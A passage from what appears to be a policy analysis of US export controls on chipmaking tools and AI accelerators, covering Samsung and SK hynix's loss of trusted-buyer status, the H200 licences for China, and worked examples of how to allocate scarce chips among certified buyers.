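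TSMC said it would keep the plant running and was talking to the US government. Taiwan's economy ministry said the decision would make the plant's operations less predictable but would not make the island's chip industry less competitive. Nanjing accounted for about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity, so the company had much less at stake than Samsung and SK hynix.

### From 1,000 applications to an annual licence

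BIS expected the removal of the three published companies to bring 1,000 more licence applications a year. It estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, which covers filling in the form but not the time officials need to review it. The program was originally meant to spare officials these reviews, and they soon looked for a way to avoid them.

IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools* reports that the United States issued annual licences to Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026. Under an earlier proposal from officials, each company would state the types and amounts of equipment it needed for the year, and officials would review everything at once. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that the licences also limit quantities.

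An annual licence fixes two weaknesses of VEU status. Officials see the year's orders before the goods leave, and the company has to answer questions again every year. But if a machine at a chip plant fails in a way the company did not foresee, the repair may have to wait for permission.

The licences have not stopped the plants from modernising. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are spending more on equipment in China through 2027 to upgrade existing lines that make NAND, the memory used for storage. *Reuters* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds that Samsung says it is upgrading in close cooperation with Washington. This seems to conflict with BIS's statement that it would not license upgrades. BIS may have made exceptions, or the companies may be using equipment that does not need a US licence.

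In early November 2026, SK hynix and Commerce were still negotiating a licence to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. No decision had become public by 4 December.

### The factory in New York

SK hynix also wanted to expand at Dalian. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and counted on higher output in China to help pay for them. According to AsiaOne's Reuters report, Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed keen on the investment, but in late October Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, maintained that the United States did not want more American tools used to expand or upgrade capacity in China.

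Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) reports that the extra licences for Dalian had still not been granted. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path for the investment. A source quoted in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) said a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed to the decision.

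Kessler's refusal to make an exception is defensible, because granting one in return for investment in America would let companies buy their way out of a security rule. But the refusal also did harm, some of it to the United States. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Chinese state media have used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

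### When the threat of withdrawal deters

A trusted buyer caught diverting goods mainly loses future supply. By the condition given earlier, this threat deters diversion only if the value of that supply, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from diversion.

Suppose a diversion would earn $50 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The buyer must then stand to lose more than:

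$50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million

A large cloud company could easily lose that much, but a shell company could not, so the threat of withdrawal cannot replace vetting for shell companies.

Detection also has to lead to punishment. If the government acts on only half of the violations it finds, the chance of punishment falls to 5 percent and the buyer must have $1 billion at stake. The real share may be lower, since several governments in the arms cases broke their promises without any known penalty.

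The condition also assumes that the buyer loses its supply, but withdrawing VEU status alone only returns the buyer to ordinary licensing, which is less convenient. Samsung and SK hynix kept their plants running after they lost their status. If trusted status saves a buyer $500 per chip, as in the earlier example, losing it would cost the buyer $500 million only if it planned to purchase a million more chips.

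A government that wants to deter diversion must therefore be ready to refuse the company licences as well, or to put it on the Entity List. The committee can add a company to that list by majority vote too.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Withdrawal stops future deliveries under the status but does not bring back goods that have already arrived, because US officials cannot seize them abroad. BIS's notices of 2009 and 2011 say that the old conditions still apply to earlier shipments, so a former validated end-user may not simply resell its equipment. But by withdrawing the status, the government gives up one of its means of enforcing those conditions.

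The effect of withdrawal depends on the goods. A chip plant needs a steady supply of spare parts and chemicals, so an exporting state can gradually slow production by cutting them off. This gives the state some influence over machines delivered years ago.

AI accelerators need much less from their maker once they are running. In the fleet mentioned earlier, operators replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year because of faults. If a data centre lost its supply and could replace none of them, the share still working after five years would be:

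(1 − 0.0045)⁵ ≈ 0.98

An operator that lost trusted status would miss newer chips, and the ones it had would eventually be out of date. But a buyer that mainly wanted one large cluster would already have it. The threat of withdrawal is strongest against a buyer that expects to keep ordering, and it weakens after the last big delivery.

### Removing companies that did nothing wrong

A government must be able to withdraw trusted status even from buyers that behave well, so that it can respond when a technology becomes more dangerous or relations with the host country worsen. But a buyer that may lose its status whatever it does has less reason to behave well.

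Suppose a buyer's supply is worth $100 million a year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance the government will cut it off for reasons unrelated to the buyer's conduct. The supply will last 10 years on average, so it is worth about $1 billion, ignoring interest. If diversion has a 10 percent chance of being detected, its expected loss is $100 million, twice the $50 million gain.

Suppose policy becomes less stable and the yearly chance of a cut-off rises to 25 percent. The supply then lasts four years on average and is worth $400 million. The expected loss from diversion falls to $40 million, so cheating now pays, even though the inspectors are just as good as before.

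The danger is smaller than the example suggests if blameless companies keep most of their supply. Samsung and SK hynix received licences for their existing plants, whereas a company caught diverting equipment could expect much harsher treatment. This difference in treatment keeps buyers honest. Neither company has shown signs of complying less since losing its status. But SK hynix's trouble at Dalian suggests that a company with a clean record may still be unable to grow, which reduces the difference.

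Governments can limit the damage by giving trusted status a fixed term, so that buyers know how long they can rely on it, and by renewing it for those that pass inspection. They can also state publicly whether a removed company did anything wrong. From 2009 to 2016, BIS routinely said in its removal notices that the companies had not engaged in prohibited activities or "activities of concern", but it left that sentence out of its 2024 and 2025 notices.

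## Sharing out frontier compute among certified buyers

Granting or withdrawing trusted status matters more when chips are scarce. If a chipmaker can sell every accelerator it makes, selling one to an approved buyer makes another buyer wait. Officials who certify buyers then also influence who can train the most advanced AI models.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of closed AI models whose developers had used 10²⁶ operations or more to train them, because BIS considered the amount of computing a reasonable guide to a model's power. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, as assumed earlier, then:

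Days needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (chips × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400)

| Chips | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 292 days |
| 75,000 | 39 days |
| 500,000 | 6 days |

A developer with 1,000 chips cannot compete at this scale, however trustworthy it is. This is true even though very large clusters lose some speed because their chips have to exchange data, and better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability.

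Export controls can set who may buy (eligibility) and how much each buyer may have (allocation). The original VEU program dealt mainly with eligibility, since an approved factory could order as much of a listed item as its business needed. An ordinary licence covers a stated quantity, so it settles both. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to settle both for most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as dictating who could import chips, how many, and where they could go.

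### Country caps and company shares

The rule gave each country outside the close allies and the embargoed group an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licences up to that total and refusal above it, according to the law firm alert Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The allocation works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

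Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) rounds this to 50,000 and notes that chips below the control threshold, such as NVIDIA's H20, did not count. A government that reached an agreement with the United States could double its allocation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). For comparison, a single data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, held 100,000 chips, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

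Every country in the group had the same allocation, so India would have had no more than Switzerland. But some chips could enter a country without counting against its allocation. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Data centres with national VEU status had a separate limit.

Companies with universal VEU status faced limits proportional to their total AI computing power. They could place no more than 25 percent of it outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole allocation, while one with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there.

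BIS deliberately set the quarterly caps for national VEU status about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A company in Brazil with this status could have built a data centre fit for the previous year's best models. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

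BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. To enforce them, BIS would have had to add up every exporter's sales to every country and estimate a year ahead how large a frontier cluster would be. If its estimate had been too low, trusted companies would have fallen further behind than intended.

### The 50 percent limit and priority for American buyers

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires an exporter to show BIS that the total processing performance it exports to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product. The comparison runs from the product's first American delivery to the date of the application. A chipmaker that has delivered a million H200s in the United States may send up to 500,000 to China, which is a third of the combined total.

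BIS said this limit and the rule's other conditions were meant to stop China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The limit serves that aim only partly, because it leaves out the chips China makes, rents abroad or obtains from smugglers. It also doesn't cap how many any one buyer can receive, so a single Chinese company could in theory get all 500,000.

A priority rule instead decides who is served first. The GAIN AI Act would have put American customers ahead of buyers in countries of concern, and the January rule has a similar condition against delaying American orders. The supply left for foreign buyers depends on American demand. If a chipmaker can produce 500,000 chips and American customers want 400,000, foreign buyers can have 100,000. If American customers want 600,000, foreign buyers get none, and the rule has the same effect as a ban.

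Congress is also considering the AI Overwatch Act, which Faisal reports would bar sales of newer, Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. This would set China's allocation of those chips at zero. The act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would also make the administration notify lawmakers before certain exports, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, praised Mast's search for a compromise but remained concerned about H200 sales, which his own bill would prohibit (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill.

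### 879,868 chips on paper

In November 2026 Mast used his legal authority to release licensing records that are normally confidential. According to the BIS summary, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the same figures in rounded form.

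EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists these buyers:

| Chinese company, with subsidiaries | NVIDIA chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These add up to 572,000, so other buyers account for about 308,000.

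The figure 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that BIS applied a ceiling to each buyer's purchases from each chipmaker, though the January rule contains none. NVIDIA had applied in December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, about six times the number of NVIDIA chips in Tencent's row. If there was a ceiling, it did not limit a corporate group's total, because Tencent and ByteDance could each buy 75,000 chips from each maker.

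A single allotment of 75,000 H200s is 50% larger than the three-year allocation the AI Diffusion Rule gave an entire country such as Switzerland. The two policies come from different administrations, but they show how much the permitted quantity can change while the chips stay much the same.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are also on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. This raises the question of how BIS satisfied itself that they would not use the chips for military work, since the exporter must confirm that no military end-user is involved. Being on the list does not prove that a company would do so. The committee also said that some of NVIDIA's applications named intermediaries that public reports had linked to diversion risks.

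A licence approval does not mean that the chips have shipped. In February a Commerce official told Congress that NVIDIA had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the licences as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler said that shipments had begun but were "very few", Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld write. NVIDIA has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

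Companies may be able to use the unused approvals later. These approvals could also weaken the 50 percent limit. The rule compares exports with American deliveries at the time of each application. If BIS counts only chips that have already shipped, several licences whose chips haven't shipped could each pass the test but together exceed the limit. BIS could prevent this by counting approved chips as exported until the licence expires.

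### Five buyers and 500,000 chips

Suppose five certified buyers ask for 500,000, 300,000, 150,000, 40,000 and 10,000 chips, a million in total, but only 500,000 are available. Here are three ways to share them out.

With unlimited status, officials decide only which buyers are eligible, and the seller decides how to divide the chips among them. A seller that fills the biggest order first sends all 500,000 chips to the largest buyer. If it instead cuts every order by half, the largest buyer receives 250,000 and the smallest 5,000. Proportional cuts reward buyers for exaggerating their orders. If the largest buyer doubles its request to a million, total orders rise to 1.5 million and each buyer receives a third of what it requested. The largest buyer's share grows to about 333,000, while the smallest buyer's falls to 3,333.

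A cap of 30 percent of supply limits each buyer to 150,000 chips. The three largest receive 150,000 each and the other two get everything they asked for, which uses up the supply exactly:

150,000 + 150,000 + 150,000 + 40,000 + 10,000 = 500,000

The third method raises a buyer's limit as it passes checks. Suppose each buyer's limit starts at 5 percent of supply, or 25,000 chips, and rises to 10, 20 and finally 30 percent after successive checks. The largest buyer can hold 25,000 chips at first, then 50,000, 100,000 and finally 150,000. The smallest gets its full 10,000 at the start.

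| Method | Chips exposed if the largest buyer diverts everything | Chips the smallest buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited status, biggest order first | 500,000 | 0 |
| Unlimited status, equal cuts | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Cap of 30 percent | 150,000 | 10,000 |
| Growing shares, before the first check | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Growing shares, after three passed checks | 150,000 | 10,000 |

The cap reduces the worst loss and helps the small buyers, but the largest buyer gets less than a third of what it wanted, even if it is the safest of the five. The cap also has to apply to corporate groups, because otherwise two subsidiaries of one parent could hold 60 percent between them.

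Growing shares look best in the table, but their value depends on the inspections. Suppose the largest buyer diverts every chip from the beginning, and each check has a chance *p* of catching it and stopping further deliveries. The average number of chips it receives is:

25,000 + 25,000(1 − *p*) + 50,000(1 − *p*)² + 50,000(1 − *p*)³

If *p* is 50 percent, the answer is about 56,000, far below the 150,000 under a simple cap. If *p* is 10 percent, it is about 124,000, so the extra checks achieve little. They achieve nothing against a buyer that behaves perfectly until the last delivery, although that buyer would at least have used its chips as promised until then.

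Holding chips back until buyers pass their checks is also expensive. Only 110,000 chips go out in the first stage, which leaves 390,000 in reserve, worth $11.7 billion at $30,000 each. With a check every six months, the three largest buyers would wait 18 months for their full share. The seller would want to offer the remaining chips to other customers, perhaps domestic ones, and might then have none left when the original buyers passed their checks.

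### Changes to the design

The earlier failures suggest several changes that could accompany any of these methods. One is expiring status, which BIS already uses for G42 and Core42 and, in effect, for Samsung and SK hynix. An end date is useful because a buyer's standing can change after approval, as happened with the H200 licences. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some of the approved Chinese buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The main drawback is that renewals take officials' time, which is already short at BIS. If a renewal took one official two weeks, 100 buyers on yearly terms would require about four full-time officials, which seems affordable compared with the value of the chips.

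The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was a form of size-based tier. A university that wanted 1,000 chips would not have had to apply for trusted status, though some other export rules would still have applied. But a hundred companies that each used the full exception could together have received about 170,000 H100s a year, more than the largest buyer gets under the 30 percent cap. Gibson Dunn notes that the limit applied to each buyer even if it used several exporters, so enforcing it would have required someone to combine competing exporters' sales records. A size-based tier therefore needs light checks on who owns each buyer and a few random inspections.

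A financial bond would deal with the shell company that has nothing to lose. The buyer would deposit money, or provide a bank guarantee, and forfeit it if it diverted the chips. By the deterrence condition used earlier, if diversion earns $10,000 a chip and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the bond must exceed:

$10,000 ÷ 0.10 = $100,000 a chip

The smallest buyer in the example would have to post a $1 billion bond to buy $300 million worth of chips. If inspectors caught half of all diverters, a $200 million bond would be enough. Bonds would therefore be hardest on honest small buyers where inspection was weak.

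Perhaps for that reason, bonds appear to have no prominent sponsor in the American debate on AI chips. They may also need new legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the law bars BIS from charging fees to consider or issue export licences. A refundable deposit is arguably not a fee, but a buyer that lost $1 billion would challenge that in court.

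Independent auditors have more support. Avellar and Grunewald propose them for cloud providers, and the draft Chip Security Act accepts audits as one option. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS may disqualify a chip-testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find a replacement. The same power over auditors would discourage careless work, but using it would be disruptive if most buyers relied on one or two firms. The main drawbacks of audits are the fees and the risk that auditors are lenient with the companies that pay them. The government could reduce that risk by choosing each buyer's auditor and changing it regularly.

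BIS already publishes the membership list for most validated end-users, which lets outsiders find what officials missed, as the Wisconsin Project did with the Beijing warehouse. For the H200 approvals, by contrast, Commerce gave Congress a confidential list, and the public saw the details only when Mast released them. The main risks of publication are to suppliers' commercial secrets and the security of the sites. Publishing the buyer, its ultimate parent and an approximate quantity, while giving exact addresses only to inspectors and Congress, would avoid much of that harm. But withholding addresses would also have made the shared address in Beijing harder to notice.

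Shared facilities would help small buyers more than any of the other changes. A US federal task force proposed one for American researchers, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later. An exporting state could let universities and start-ups abroad pool their orders in the same way. A university with 1,000 chips would need 8 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If ten such universities pooled their chips, any one of them could finish the run in 292 days by using all 10,000. They would also split the fixed cost of certification, so at the $5 million a year assumed earlier, each would pay $500,000.

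Inspectors would have one building to visit instead of ten. But the universities would have to compete for time on the machines, and a committee would have to decide whose project came first. That moves the allocation problem from the exporting government to the facility. The operator would also have to screen every user, which is harder than counting chips.

### The case for tight and loose allocation

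The argument for generous allocation is that buyers who can't get enough American chips will turn to Chinese ones. Each buyer that switches gives a Chinese chipmaker revenue and a reason to improve its products, and the buyer's engineers learn to write software for Chinese hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service, some in the US debate want to remove controls on advanced chips to help US companies compete and perhaps make Chinese firms more dependent on US suppliers. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes a broader case for exports, arguing that American standards will spread with American technology, but it also calls for rigorous and consistent security rules to prevent diversion. The Trump administration also says that the chips it allows into China are generations behind the latest ones.

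Supporters of tight allocation reply that an older American chip can still outperform anything China makes. The think tank FDD (2026) describes the H200 as far more advanced than any competing Chinese component, and six times as powerful as the other American chips allowed into the Chinese market. On this view, selling it in quantity fills the gap that the controls were meant to create. The calculation above supports part of their case, since 75,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. Allocating too many chips is also harder to correct than allocating too few, because a government can approve more the next year but can't recall chips already sold.

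Both sides predict how Chinese buyers will respond, and the H200 has partly tested those predictions. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest strong demand from Chinese companies, even if some suppliers asked for more than they expected to get. But few chips had arrived by July. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that China already pursued technological self-reliance and restricted foreign firms as its own became more capable. If Beijing limits purchases regardless of what Washington allows, generous licences will do less to keep Chinese customers than their supporters hope, but they will also transfer less computing power to China while the chips stay unsold.

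The risk of losing customers is probably greater in countries that have no chip industry to protect. A data-centre operator in Brazil or Malaysia can choose its supplier largely on price, performance and speed of delivery, so a long wait for an American licence gives it a reason to buy Chinese chips. A strict limit may also improve security less there than in China, provided that inspectors can visit the site and the operator screens its remote customers. The hardest case is a buyer with a good record that wants more chips than inspectors have time to check. A government can make the buyer wait or accept a larger possible loss, and it can use the method in the five-buyer example to estimate that loss before deciding.
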